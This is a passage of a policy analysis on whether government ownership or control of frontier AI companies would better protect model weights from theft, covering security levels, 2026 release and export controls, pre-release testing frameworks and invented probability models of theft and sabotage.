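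The largest item is a set of data centres costing tens of billions of dollars. Nevo would start with small pilot sites that could run a finished model but not train one. In an emergency, these sites could also house a model whose dangerous abilities were discovered only after training. The government would own the full-scale centres, and partnerships with companies would operate them, much as contractors run the Energy Department's national laboratories. Government ownership goes beyond help because it would let the government decide who enters the centres. But the government could own them without owning the AI company or directing its research.

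Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) recommend many of the same measures in *AI Security Priorities*. They asked more than twenty experts what would most improve AI security. The experts rated a national strategy for deterring theft and sabotage most important, and a government can pursue one without any power over the victim. Partnerships between government and AI companies ranked sixth in importance. Government-backed vetting came tenth in a separate ranking of measures by value for effort. For example, investigators could check AI staff for links to foreign intelligence without putting them through the full clearance process.

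Gekker and colleagues estimate that companies could reach SL3 in about a year and SL4 in two to three years with private investment. They think SL5 would take at least five years and active support from national security agencies. Nevo's sprint would have to finish sooner than they estimate or leave some of the work undone.

Some of the paper's authors could profit from its recommendations. Three of the twelve work for Irregular, a company that sells security tests and audits to AI companies and governments, and two of those three founded it and own shares. Irregular's staff also helped design the interviews and the workshop. According to the paper's disclosure, its proposals on testing, auditing, standards and partnerships could expand Irregular's market. RAND gave the disclosure to reviewers with no financial stake and asked them to look for bias. The recommendation on vetting deserves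 a little more trust, since vetting isn't among the services the disclosure lists.

These sources, which agree that SL5 needs government support, are also less independent than they look because they come partly from one small group. Sella Nevo wrote the sprint proposal and is a senior author of the Gekker paper, and Ladish said that conversations with RAND's authors had shaped his views.

Jason Ross Arnold is a political scientist who has written about the harms of government secrecy. In *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* (2025), he proposed leaving low-risk models unregulated and requiring safety tests and some secrecy for medium-risk ones. The most dangerous models would go into data centres that the government audits, staff would need clearances, and the law would treat the models and the methods behind them as state secrets. These rules would be mandatory, but companies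 would still own and build the models. Arnold thought a full programme like the Manhattan Project "may not be necessary".

### How cleared contractors work

Defence contractors already work under an arrangement of this kind. An agency that needs secret work done first sponsors the company for a facility clearance. The government examines the company, including any foreign ownership, and the company appoints a security officer to make sure it follows the rules. Investigators then vet the employees who will do the work, and the government decides who gets a clearance. Cleared employees may see only the secrets their jobs require. Inspectors visit, and a company that breaks the rules can lose its clearance and the contracts that depend on it.

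The four best-known American developers, OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI, are already defence contractors. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave each of them a contract worth up to $200 million to bring AI further into warfighting, as Forever Wars' *How To Expropriate An Artificial Intelligence Oligarchy* recounts. Such a contract can impose strict rules on the work done for the Pentagon without applying them to the company's other copies of the same model.

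The main difference between an AI company and Lockheed Martin is public use. Lockheed can keep the whole design of a stealth aircraft behind the same barriers because the public never needs to use the aircraft. An AI company sells access to its models to millions of people and keeps copies of the weights on many servers. The contractor system suits unreleased models much better, since only the company's staff use them, and these are the models most worth protecting.

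The government also has less bargaining power over AI companies than over traditional contractors. By May 2026 Anthropic's revenue was approaching $47 billion a year, according to Fortune. A contract worth $200 million in total is less than 0.5% of that. If the government attached expensive conditions covering all of Anthropic's weights to such a contract, the company could turn it down.

The contractor system has not always kept secrets either. Ladish described how Chinese spies stole plans for the F-35 fighter after the United States had spent more than $50 billion on its designs and technology. They got in through some of the less secure companies on the project and worked their way into others. The government had set the security terms, so the theft is evidence against both government control and leaving the work to private companies.

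Ladish believed that governments have the best attackers but technology companies have most of the best defenders. Government agencies struggle to match the companies' pay. He thought that simply handing security over to the government would be "a recipe for disaster". He wanted a partnership instead, though he wasn't sure whether it would have to involve partial nationalisation.

### Who pays for security

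A company can refuse government help, and it may have good commercial reasons to. Nevo cites competition, as in Aschenbrenner's argument, and the fact that a company suffers only part of the harm when somebody steals its model or tampers with it. For example, if a foreign state hides a weakness in a model for use in a future war, the company's peacetime profits don't change.

Suppose, as an invented example, that better protection costs a company $3 billion and cuts the chance of a model being stolen from 50 per cent to 10 per cent. If a theft would cost the company $5 billion, the protection saves it $2 billion on average, so the company has no financial reason to buy it. If the same theft would cost the whole country $50 billion, the protection is worth $20 billion to the country. The government could solve this without running the company, either by paying it slightly more than $1 billion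 or by making the protection compulsory.

The cost of SL5 is unknown. Ladish guessed that it might take a third of an AI company's budget, but warned that the figure wasn't well calibrated. He thought ordinary incentives might get companies to SL3, and some of them to SL4, but no further.

A rule for all American companies would slow them all down together, so none would fall behind another. It would not slow foreign competitors, so the security would still have to save more time than it lost. In the earlier illustration, a theft gained the rival six months of progress. If strict security cuts the chance of such a theft by 40 percentage points, it saves 2.4 months on average, which is also the time lost to a 20 per cent slowdown over a year. Under these assumptions, Aschenbrenner's 10 per cent slowdown would be worthwhile, but a 30 per cent slowdown would not. The same would be true if the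 government owned the companies.

The table lists what companies lack and how much power a government would need in order to supply it.

| What companies lack | How a government can supply it | Power it needs over the company |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of current threats | Warnings and classified briefings | None |
| Deep vetting | Clearances under a contract, or a new vetting law | A say in who may work on the model |
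| Realistic tests | Attacks by state hackers | Permission to attack, and ideally power to order repairs |
| Money | Grants, tax relief or promises to buy | None, though it can attach conditions |
| An SL5 site | A government-owned data centre | Control of the building |
| Protection from less careful competitors | One standard for every company | Power to inspect and punish |

Premise 4 is right that purely voluntary help is unlikely to be enough. A company that accepts every warning and every free test may still decline to spend a third of its budget on security while its competitors spend much less. But the mildest form of control that would change this is a binding standard, which leaves the companies private and separate.

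### Stopping work until security is ready

A government in full control could go beyond enforcing a standard and order researchers to stop until their security was good enough. Companies can also do this themselves. On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the main training of its next model from November to January, partly to improve the security of its weights. Rojas (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company also moved more than 100 technical staff off work on advancing its models. Amodei said the delay could grow if the company wasn't satisfied with its progress by January, according to Johnson (2026) in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*.

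The delay shows that a leading company will sometimes give up speed for security. But it is very short compared with the five years or more that Gekker and colleagues expect SL5 to take. Anthropic also chose how long the delay would be, and will judge for itself whether the security is good enough. Nobody outside the company can make it wait longer, and its competitors don't have to wait at all.

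Amodei seems to accept this. Ortutay reports that in the same announcement, Amodei called for the government to block companies from training or releasing models above certain capability levels unless safety and security had improved to match. Anthropic's proposed law would also set security requirements for model weights and let the authorities block risky models, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. A regulator with these powers could halt a private company's work, just as a nuclear regulator can shut down a private reactor.

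Aschenbrenner doubted that regulation could keep up. In *IV. The Project* he predicted a period when the situation would change every week and officials would have to make life-or-death decisions on poor evidence, which he thought would be more like fighting a war than setting safety standards. This is a serious objection to a regulator that takes two years to write a rule, but a weaker one to a regulator with emergency powers. The Commerce Department's order reached Anthropic late on a Friday afternoon, so the government can already act quickly against a company it doesn't own. However, existing law may not let the government stop a training run, and Congress would probably need to grant that power explicitly.

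A government that ran its own project might also be reluctant to stop it. Gibbons quotes the commission that recommended a national programme in 2024 as wanting one "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" advanced AI. Aschenbrenner imagined officials considering whether to delay a training run for three months just as they learned that China had stolen the weights. They would be under pressure to continue, much as the CIA unit that lost its hacking tools had prioritized building weapons over protecting them. A regulator that isn't responsible for winning the race has less reason to overlook bad security.

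According to The AI Daily Brief, more than 1,100 people, including Amodei and senior scientists from OpenAI and Meta, have signed a statement that competitive pressure prevents any company or country from slowing down alone. If that is true of countries, a government that took over the companies would face the same pressure.

### Giving up revenue and public access

An air-gapped model can't serve ordinary customers, so SL5 could cost a company the income from its best product. A government doesn't need to make a profit and could accept the loss. This may be the best security argument for government control rather than just a security standard, because companies would fiercely resist a rule that threatened to bankrupt them.

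Anthropic's delay is a little evidence that investors will tolerate some sacrifice. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company's shares rose on the news. But the delay didn't affect any model already on sale, and investors might react differently if a company withdrew its best product for a year. Most of Anthropic's competitors would find such a withdrawal even harder than Anthropic would. In June, Fortune described Anthropic as the only partial exception to the industry's heavy losses.

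The government could cover a company's lost income without taking control of it, either by paying it to keep a model off the market or by promising to buy its services. Taxpayers would bear the cost under nationalisation too. Paying a private company might cost more, since its shareholders would want a profit, but the government wouldn't have to buy the company first.

A government that owns part of a company can also force it to accept losses. According to R Street, the Trump administration used its special stake in U.S. Steel to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois. A similar veto could keep a model off the market, but whether the government used it that way would depend largely on why it had taken its stake. If it had bought shares to receive some of the profits, as officials discussed in 2026, it would have a new reason to keep the best models on sale.

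Shutting off public access requires the least control of the three. The Commerce Department's order cut off every foreign customer without the government owning a share of Anthropic. Having fewer customers would reduce the chances for distillation, but the weights would still be on the same servers, behind the same defences.

A government could halt an AI company's work under a licensing law, replace its lost revenue through a contract and restrict access by order, all without owning the company. Full control would let it do all three faster and with less argument, which could matter in an emergency. But it would then have to keep the skilled defenders Ladish described, many of whom might leave for private companies.

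### Nationalisation for reasons other than theft

Many people who want to nationalise AI companies have reasons other than foreign spying. In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, Ackerman (2026) argues that the government should take the companies without paying for them, because a few very rich men shouldn't control a technology that threatens people's lives, jobs and freedom. He proposes using the Defense Production Act, though it no longer lets the government seize property.

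Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* argues for public AI that would serve democratic values instead of profits, and favours scientific cooperation over competition between companies. That might suit a public research programme, but an SL5 facility works in nearly the opposite way, since its staff may not discuss their work with colleagues in other groups. A government that nationalised the companies for these reasons could make their methods easier to steal.

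In his R Street essay, Adam Thierer rejects both full nationalisation and partial government stakes. He argues that they would replace competition with political favours, weaken the United States against its rivals and give officials influence over what AI systems tell people. He doesn't discuss the theft of weights, and a narrow security standard would avoid many of the dangers he describes.

One of his examples does bear on security. The economist Alfred Kahn found that regulators who are responsible for an industry's success come to protect the companies they oversee. Kahn later ran the board that regulated American airlines, and decided that the only solution was to abolish it. An agency that both owned a frontier AI project and inspected its security would be even more tempted to protect the project, because any failures it reported would be its own.

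## Control over a model's release and protection of its weights

In 2026 the US government gained considerable power over who could use the most capable AI models, without taking ownership of any company that makes them. It slowed one launch, forced a company to withdraw two models and asked developers to submit others for inspection before release. But such measures make the weights harder to steal only if they change where the weights are, who can access them or how well they are guarded.

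### From the Pentagon's dispute to the October task force

The year's first confrontation was over military use of a model. Anthropic refused to give the military unrestricted use for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon responded by designating the company a supply chain risk, which effectively barred defence contractors from using its technology, according to the Al Habtoor Research Centre. The Defense Production Act was raised in February as a way to make the company comply. The two sides were still in court in April, when Anthropic revealed how good Mythos Preview was at finding software flaws.

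Officials then turned to what such models might do once released. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had already agreed voluntarily to let a federal standards agency test their major new models before and after release. Other leading developers joined in May, according to the James Madison Institute, a think tank that fears such testing could turn into licensing.

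On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It calls for a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to "covered frontier models" for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The director of the NSA decides which models are covered, using a classified test of their hacking ability. The order does not authorise compulsory licensing.

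Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls to order Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check its customers' nationality on that scale, so it disabled both models for everyone, according to Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026). Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day.

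On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners at the government's request. OpenAI said this kind of process shouldn't become the long-term default, RANE (2026) reported. The administration cleared a broad launch on 8 July, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Later that month, CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reported that officials had begun choosing who could use the newest models early, a choice Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves. A White House official told CNBC that the White House doesn't approve private companies' releases.

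Officials finished the voluntary framework by the start of August and showed it to selected companies, but didn't publish it. On 4 October Trump announced an AI task force, the "Super Intelligence Force", under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. Nine days later, Conner (2026) called the result a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*, an analysis for the legal publication Lawfare.

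### What each measure changed for the weights

The order of 12 June was the strongest use of government power in this sequence, and it had little to do with theft. The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that officials seemed to be worried about a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards. Anthropic disabled the models, but the weights stayed on its servers, where a spy who already had access could still have copied them.

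The order did affect some people inside the company. American export rules treat showing controlled technology to a foreign national as an export, even within the United States, and the directive explicitly covered Anthropic's foreign employees. For 18 days, therefore, the government decided which of the company's staff could use the two models.

Nationality is a poor substitute for vetting. Hall, Greenglass, Snowden and Schulte were all American citizens, so a rule against foreigners would have stopped none of them. Such a rule could also weaken a company's defences by removing foreign engineers who help protect the model.

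The Commerce Department lifted the controls after Anthropic added more safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*. If these were defences against jailbreaking, as the dispute suggests, they would offer little protection if the weights were stolen, since the thief could often remove them.

The dispute with the Pentagon might have made the weights harder to protect. Staff can usually get security clearances only if their company has a classified contract, which a company the Pentagon has labelled a supply chain risk would struggle to win. Without cleared staff, the developer could lose help in keeping spies out.

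The table sets out the public evidence on each measure.

| Measure | Where the weights are | Who can reach them | How well they are guarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon dispute, from February | No change | No change | Possibly worse, if clearances become harder to get |
| Testing agreements, May | Not stated | Government testers can use the models | No published standard |
| Executive order, 2 June | Left to the framework | Officials, if the developer agrees | "Appropriate" protection, not defined |
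| Security memorandum, 5 June | Encourages copies on government networks | More agencies | Voluntary help for companies |
| Export controls, 12–30 June | No change | Foreign staff lose access | No change |
| Limited release of GPT-5.6, 26 June | No change | No change | No change |
| Unpublished framework, August | Reportedly high-security storage during the review | Reportedly fewer employees, with access logs | Level unknown |

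The October task force isn't in the table because announcing it didn't change any server's security. The task force might later recommend measures that would.

### The missing security standard

Neither of the two main federal texts of June 2026 sets a mandatory standard for how companies store weights. The executive order makes the government's access subject to "appropriate" cybersecurity and insider-risk requirements but does not define them. Even a strict definition would apply only to models that developers had chosen to submit.

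The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed three days after the order, addresses security more directly. It directed the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies to form partnerships with AI companies within 120 days, by 3 October. The partnerships could include help with vetting staff, warnings about threats, joint attack exercises and better protection for data centres. Nevo's plan for a sprint to SL5 contains many of the same measures. However, companies can decline the help, and the memorandum includes no test of whether a partnership has made a model harder to steal.

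The memorandum also ordered guidance on basic AI security practices by the same date. The guidance is for the "national security enterprise", meaning the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and other bodies with a security role. It could improve protection for the copies the government holds without changing how the company protects its original.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 requires large developers to publish how they secure unreleased weights, but it lets them choose the level of security.

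The unpublished framework may contain firmer protections. People briefed on it told Axios for *Scoop* (2026) that during the 30-day review, models would be kept in high-security environments with detailed logs of who used them, and that employees' access would be limited. These measures would protect weights, and they are the only ones in the sequence that seem to govern storage directly. But the report doesn't make clear whether the environments belong to the company or the government, whose employees face limits, or which attackers the storage is supposed to stop, so its description could fit either SL3 or SL5 security.

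The timing also limits what the framework can do. A company may use a new model internally for months before release and keeps the weights afterwards. According to Axios, officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible. High-security storage would then begin near the end of the period in which theft is most damaging. The America First Policy Institute calls undisclosed models in internal use a loophole in the June policies.

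The administration has refused to let the public check any of this. The nonprofit Protect Democracy asked for the framework on 7 August and then sued for it. On 30 October officials replied that they had found 30 records totalling 60 pages and would release none, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). One is a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July. Officials withheld it under exemptions for classified information, material that other laws protect, and privileged internal discussions. Seven pages are too few for a detailed security standard, though the document could refer to one.

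Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the government receives weights or only a connection to them, what level of protection it requires, whether anyone inspects the storage, or what happens to a copy after the 30 days. Conner adds that it is unclear which models the framework covers and whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Because the rules are secret, nobody can cite the framework as evidence that government control has improved security. The rules could still be strict, so the refusal isn't evidence that the weights are badly protected.

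Even the companies may not have the final text. Axios reported in a second *Scoop* (2026) that officials had shared a draft and accepted edits but didn't let anyone at the August meeting scan or photograph the final version, and that participants have since been relying largely on memory. An engineer can't reliably build secure storage from a colleague's memory of the rules. People in the industry also told Axios that they still didn't know who would have access to the models or review them.

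### Testing a model without taking a copy

The executive order promises the government "access" to a model, which could mean either using the model or holding a copy of its weights. In the first case, the company could keep the weights on its own servers and let officials query the model remotely, much as customers do. It could also switch off the model's safeguards for them, so they could see what a thief could do with it. Officials would then have passwords and test results worth protecting, but not the weights.

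Alternatively, the company could hand over the weights. Testers could then alter the model, study its inner workings and run it on a network with no outside connection. Having the weights would also help an intelligence agency keep its test questions secret. The order calls for a classified test of hacking ability, and the company could see any questions sent to its server. To prevent this, the agency must either run the model at its own site or use a secure area at the company that the company can't monitor.

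Los Alamos is an example of the second arrangement. In January 2025 OpenAI announced that it would put one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at the laboratory, for researchers there and at two other nuclear weapons laboratories, Livermore and Sandia. Los Alamos later moved Venado to a classified network. A computer on such a network can't send questions to OpenAI's servers over the internet, so the laboratory needed the weights on its own machine. That copy was worth stealing while it was close to the frontier, but a thief would gain much less from it now because open models are well beyond the reasoning models of early 2025.

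The June memorandum pushes agencies to hold more and newer copies of model weights. It tells them to make the most advanced models available to national security staff "without delay", and to ensure that no company can switch off or degrade an AI system the military depends on. Holding the weights is the surest way to prevent that. The memorandum also orders model exchanges that several separate government networks can use. A government that wants a reliable supply of models has good reasons for all of these measures, but each one encourages it to hold more copies.

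Suppose, as an invented example, that a foreign state has a 20 per cent chance of stealing the company's copy over the model's useful life, and a 10 per cent chance of stealing any one government copy. If the attempts are independent, adding one government copy raises the total risk from 20 to 28 per cent, and adding five raises it to about 53 per cent, even though each government copy is half as likely to be stolen as the company's. The risk would fall to 10 per cent only if the government held the sole copy, which would also end the company's sales.

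The example exaggerates the increase if all the copies sit behind the same strong defences, since a thief who can't steal one copy probably can't steal any of the five. If some agencies are less careful than others, it understates the increase. Reports that a Mythos model found weaknesses in classified government systems are a reason not to assume that every copy would be safe.

Testing can expose how a model was built as well as its weights. The Congressional Research Service expects companies in the scheme to face more probing questions about a model's architecture and training data, and warns that storing the answers in federal systems could make those systems a target. A short written answer about how a company trained its model might help a rival more than thousands of test results would.

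For most tests, then, connecting to the company's servers is safer than holding a copy of the weights. When an agency does need a copy, the risk is easier to justify if the agency keeps it at a single site, protects it at least as well as the company does, and deletes it when the tests end. Nobody outside the scheme can tell whether the framework requires any of these precautions.

### Distillation, misuse and early warning

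Release controls can still reduce harms other than weight theft. After Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5, no customer could use them for a cyberattack, and no rival could distil them. Limiting GPT-5.6 to a small group would have had a similar effect, because a few known partners are much easier to watch than millions of accounts.

These gains lasted 18 days in Anthropic's case and 12 in OpenAI's. Anthropic's other models stayed on sale throughout, and a rival could still use any answers it had already collected. An interruption of two or three weeks is small compared with an open-model lag of about three months. A model that stays restricted for months, as Mythos Preview did, is a bigger obstacle to distillation.

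A longer restriction also makes the weights more attractive to steal, because a foreign state can no longer get part of what it wants by distillation. If the government keeps a powerful model off the market without storing its weights more securely, it prevents distillation, which is easier than theft, but does nothing to prevent theft, which is more damaging. Any tighter restriction on access should therefore come with stronger protection of the weights.

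Pre-release testing could help with that, because officials can't decide which models need SL4 or SL5 until they know what the models can do. The NSA's classified test might show that one new model needs an air-gapped building and another doesn't. But neither the order nor the memorandum requires more secure storage for models designated as covered. The test also measures only hacking ability. A model that was mediocre at hacking but excellent at AI research might not be designated as covered, although its theft could do more to help a rival catch up.

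The power to block a release also gives the government leverage. A company that can't sell its best model without official approval has a strong reason to accept a security inspection, and Commerce could make an export licence conditional on the company moving its weights to safer storage. Its June letter, however, as quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), simply ended the licence requirement. The leverage is weakest where it would be most useful, over a company that plans to use a model only for its own research and so doesn't need permission to sell it.

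Companies will resist such conditions if they think officials are acting arbitrarily. Anthropic supports a legal power to block unsafe models, but objected that the June order came without a transparent process or clear technical grounds. Small Wars Journal summarises a similar complaint by the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein that the government has enormous power over frontier AI and no coherent standard for using it. With a published rule on weight storage, a company would at least know what it had to build before trying to release a model.

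### Foreign governments and the risk of being cut off

The June order also affected countries that have no frontier developer of their own. On 1 June the European Commission had confirmed an agreement with Anthropic for access to the Mythos model launched in April, according to PPC Land. Eleven days later the US government cut off every foreign user of that model's successor. The order did not cover Anthropic's older models, so it may not have affected the Commission's access, but it showed that access under a contract with an American company depends on the US government's permission.

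Governments responded mainly by seeking assurances. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, records that President Macron of France met Amodei at the G7 summit in Evian while the suspension was in force. In August it was still unclear whether any foreign government could become a trusted partner under the American framework. The European Union declined to comment for Axios's article *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), and Britain didn't reply to Axios's request.

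Others treated the episode as a reason to depend less on American companies. Reddy, in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, connected it to AI sovereignty, a country's ability to use advanced AI without another state's permission. RANE warned that American restrictions could help Chinese companies sell competing models abroad. A government that downloads a Chinese open-weight model gets one that is behind the newest models, along with any weaknesses its developers left in it, but nobody can take it away later.

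An ally that wants both the best American models and a guaranteed supply would have to ask for the weights, as American agencies also have reason to do. Each government that obtained them would add a copy in another country, with its own staff, suppliers and counterintelligence problems. Washington could refuse, or could insist on a common security standard if it had one. Otherwise, its release controls could lead allies to demand access that makes a model easier to steal.

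## Whether one government project would be harder to steal from than several companies

If allied governments held copies of a model, a thief would have more places to steal it from. A single government project would leave fewer, because one organisation would hold every American frontier model. But rival governments would also learn from the project how much the United States expected from AI, and which organisation to target. Premise 5 is that government control doesn't raise the threat enough to cancel the gain in security, and a single project is the form of control most likely to make that premise false.

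### Fewer systems to guard and more reason to attack them

Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson compared the two arrangements in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), which they call a rough research note. In a footnote to the forum version, they define centralising as merging the existing Western projects or shutting down all but the leader. Only one organisation would then train new frontier models from scratch, though other companies might still adapt those models and sell access to them.

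A single project would have fewer security systems that could fail, and perhaps fewer models to protect. It could spend more on security than any one company. It would probably also work closely with the government and could draw on the government's best protection. A reader of the essay added that a merged project would need to check only one set of software libraries, instead of a slightly different set for each of three companies.

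Hadshar and Davidson thought, however, that a single project might attract stronger attacks, and attract them before its defences were ready. Its attack surface might also be larger. Merging projects removes some of their separate security systems, but other parts of the attack surface grow with the number of people and buildings. Hadshar gave the example of three companies with 100 staff each. If a government merged them to beat China and funded the project heavily, it might employ 1,000 people instead of 300. If each employee had a 1 in 10,000 chance of leaking something important in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year would be about 3 per cent with 300 staff and 9.5 per cent with 1,000.

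Extra staff increase the risk to methods more than the risk to weights. Under RAND's SL3 limits, three companies could have 60 people between them with permission to copy weights, while one project could have only 20, however many others it employed. A large project might therefore have fewer people who could steal the weights than the three companies, but more who could explain how to train a similar model. It would also bring together methods that the companies had kept from each other, so one spy could learn more there than at any of the companies unless the project kept its research groups apart.

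### Whether centralising would make China try harder

Another reader objected that a model of a given ability is worth the same to a thief whoever built it, so the risk of theft should fall if a single project guards the model better. The authors changed the word "incentive" in their essay to "motivation" but kept their conclusion. They thought the US government's decision to pool its resources would itself help persuade the Chinese government that AI mattered above all else and that the United States meant to dominate. China might then try harder to steal a model than if a private company had built the same one. They agreed that a project set up to make AI safe would send a different signal, but thought a project to beat China was much more likely.

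Readers also questioned the danger of earlier attacks, since the thief would get a weaker model. Hadshar granted that early theft might matter less, but wasn't confident that strong security would be in place before the models became dangerous.

The signal would probably surprise Beijing less now than in 2024. According to The Cairo Review, Chinese analysts already cite the Pentagon's clash with Anthropic, and the presence of Anthropic engineers at the NSA, as proof that Washington won't let a company's values override national security. American executives who compare advanced AI to nuclear weapons add to that impression. If Beijing already regards these companies as part of the American state, it would learn little from a formal merger.

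A merger would still make theft easier to plan. A state would need only one of its few top-priority operations to target a single project. With several strong companies, it would have to guess which will build the best model or use more of those operations.

Nobody has measured how much harder China would try to steal from one government project than from several companies. It could add little effort if it already treats the leading companies as top-priority targets, or a great deal if it still treats them as standard ones.

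### Why the gain would be smaller against China

Hadshar and Davidson think centralising would do more to stop less capable thieves than to stop China. Better security raises the skill needed to steal a model, so fewer groups could do it. China is one of the most capable thieves, and competition with the United States gives it a stronger motive than most.

A reader replied that better security makes theft harder for China too, which should discourage it. Hadshar agreed that it would have some effect, but she thought a given increase in difficulty would deter skilled attackers less than others, and that China had more to gain. Centralising might also reduce China's chance of building such a model first without stealing one, which would make theft more attractive.

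This reasoning best supports a single project as a way to keep dangerous models from criminals and smaller states. Aschenbrenner's argument for a government project is mainly about China, against which the expected gain is least certain. A model that China stole could also spread to weaker states, as the NSA's tools did.

### A worked model of the risk

In an example with invented figures, three companies each have an independent 10 per cent chance of having their weights stolen in a year. The chance that all three keep their weights secure is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 72.9 per cent, so the chance of at least one theft is 27.1 per cent.

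A unit here is the effort that attackers put into one company. If each further unit spent on the same company gives them another independent 10 per cent chance of theft, the total risk from three units is 27.1 per cent however they divide them, even if all three go to the leading company.

Now suppose that a single project replaces the companies, and that attackers need two units of effort to achieve what one achieved before. If they direct the same three units at the project, its chance of keeping the weights is 0.9 to the power of 1.5, or about 85.4 per cent, so the chance of theft is about 14.6 per cent, a little over half the risk with three companies.

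That advantage disappears if attackers direct six units of effort at the project, which is six times what each company faced and twice the old total. The risk then returns to 27.1 per cent. The table also includes a much more secure project, with a tenth of a company's vulnerability.

| Units of effort against the project | Chance of theft if vulnerability is halved | Chance of theft if vulnerability is a tenth |
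|---|---|---|
| 3 | 14.6% | 3.1% |
| 6 | 27.1% | 6.1% |
| 30 | 79.4% | 27.1% |
| 100 | 99.5% | 65.1% |

The last row is included because RAND assigns an OC5 operation a budget up to a hundred times that of an OC4 operation. Money is a crude measure of effort, and doubling a budget rarely doubles the chance of success. But the gap between a standard operation and a top-priority one is so wide that halving vulnerability could easily fail to make up for it. If a government project prompted attackers to make it a top priority, it would need far better security than the companies had, possibly SL5 from its first day.

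In the model, the improvement comes entirely from the lower vulnerability. If the government halved the vulnerability of all three companies and left them separate, each would face one unit of effort and the total risk would again be 14.6 per cent. Merging them therefore helps only if the government can protect one project better than it could protect three.

### When companies share the same flaws

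The assumption that the three risks are independent is too strong. The leading companies buy chips from the same few manufacturers, their servers often contain management chips from the same Taiwanese firm, and they use much of the same software. A hidden weakness in one shared product could let a thief into all three companies.

Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance each year that such a weakness exposes every company to theft at once, and that the rest of each company's 10 per cent risk is independent. The chance of at least one theft falls from 27.1 per cent to about 19.2 per cent, because some of the thefts happen together. A single project with half the vulnerability would lose its advantage at about four units of effort, instead of six. If the companies' flaws were entirely shared, the chance of at least one theft would be only 10 per cent, and the project would be more likely to suffer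 a theft than the companies as a group once it drew more than two units of effort.

Shared flaws therefore weaken the case for merging companies to reduce the number of targets, since three companies with the same weakness are already closer to being a single target. Shared flaws do make a successful theft worse, because the thief may get three models instead of one. A rival trying to catch up would gain much less from the second and third models than from the first, although each might reveal different methods.

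### The weakest company and the limits of government help

Several projects may be only as safe as the least careful one. A reader raised this objection to Hadshar and Davidson's essay, adding that more projects also mean more people who could leak secrets or spy. In the model, if one of three companies has a 30 per cent risk of theft instead of the 10 per cent faced by the other two, the chance of at least one theft rises from 27.1 to 43.3 per cent. A foreign state that can use any of the three companies' weights has good reason to target the least secure company.

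Hadshar replied that each project needs only enough security for the risk it poses, even if a single project could be more secure. She expected that the American government could provide SL4, and maybe SL5, for two to five projects. She also doubted that a single project would have fewer people.

Her estimate is plausible for some of what a government supplies. An agency can give the same threat warning to five companies with little more effort than to one, and a vetting system that works for one set of researchers can work for another. Supplying every company with the NSA's best testers or shielded buildings would be harder. Nobody has yet built an SL5 facility for a frontier model, so there is little basis for estimating how many the government could build. Hadshar and Davidson saw no reason in principle why the government couldn't secure several projects, but noted that they weren't experts.

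A binding standard would deal with the weakest company more directly than a merger would, by requiring that company to improve its security or stop training frontier models. The authors accept that auditors might find compliance hard to check, but a government inspecting its own project would have the same difficulty.

The number of governments involved also matters. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes a project run by nine founding countries, with the United States holding 52 per cent of the votes. According to the note, a monopoly on AGI development should make the weights easier to secure, but having more participants could make security harder. To stop any one member from taking the model, the project would encrypt the weights, divide them among the founders and require two-thirds of the founders to agree before anyone could decrypt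 them. This would protect a stored copy well, but not a copy in use, because the chips have to decrypt the weights to run the model.

The same note suggests paying rivals not to steal. Countries that agreed not to train frontier models would get cheap, restricted access to the project's models and a share of its equity. This might satisfy a country that mostly wants the economic benefits, but it would do less to satisfy one that fears the project's owners will use the model against it.

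### Sabotage in place of theft

A rival that can't steal a model may try to stop its owner from finishing it. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang developed this idea in their 2025 paper *Superintelligence Strategy* and called it mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. In their view, no great power would let a rival build AI that could overpower it. It would first threaten to disrupt the rival's project and then do so, by secretly sabotaging training runs, by open cyberattack or, as a last resort, by bombing data centres. If every state expected this, none would try to build such AI.

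A national project looks much more like such an attempt than several companies competing for customers do, and it is also easier to stop. A thief needs to get into only one company, but a saboteur who wants to halt all American frontier work has to cripple every company. If three companies each had an independent 10 per cent chance of being crippled, the chance of losing all three would be 0.1 per cent. If a single project were half as vulnerable but faced three units of effort, the chance of losing everything would be 14.6 per cent, the same as for theft. The attack on a data centre that Harris and Harris' team identified suggests that sabotage can be done cheaply.

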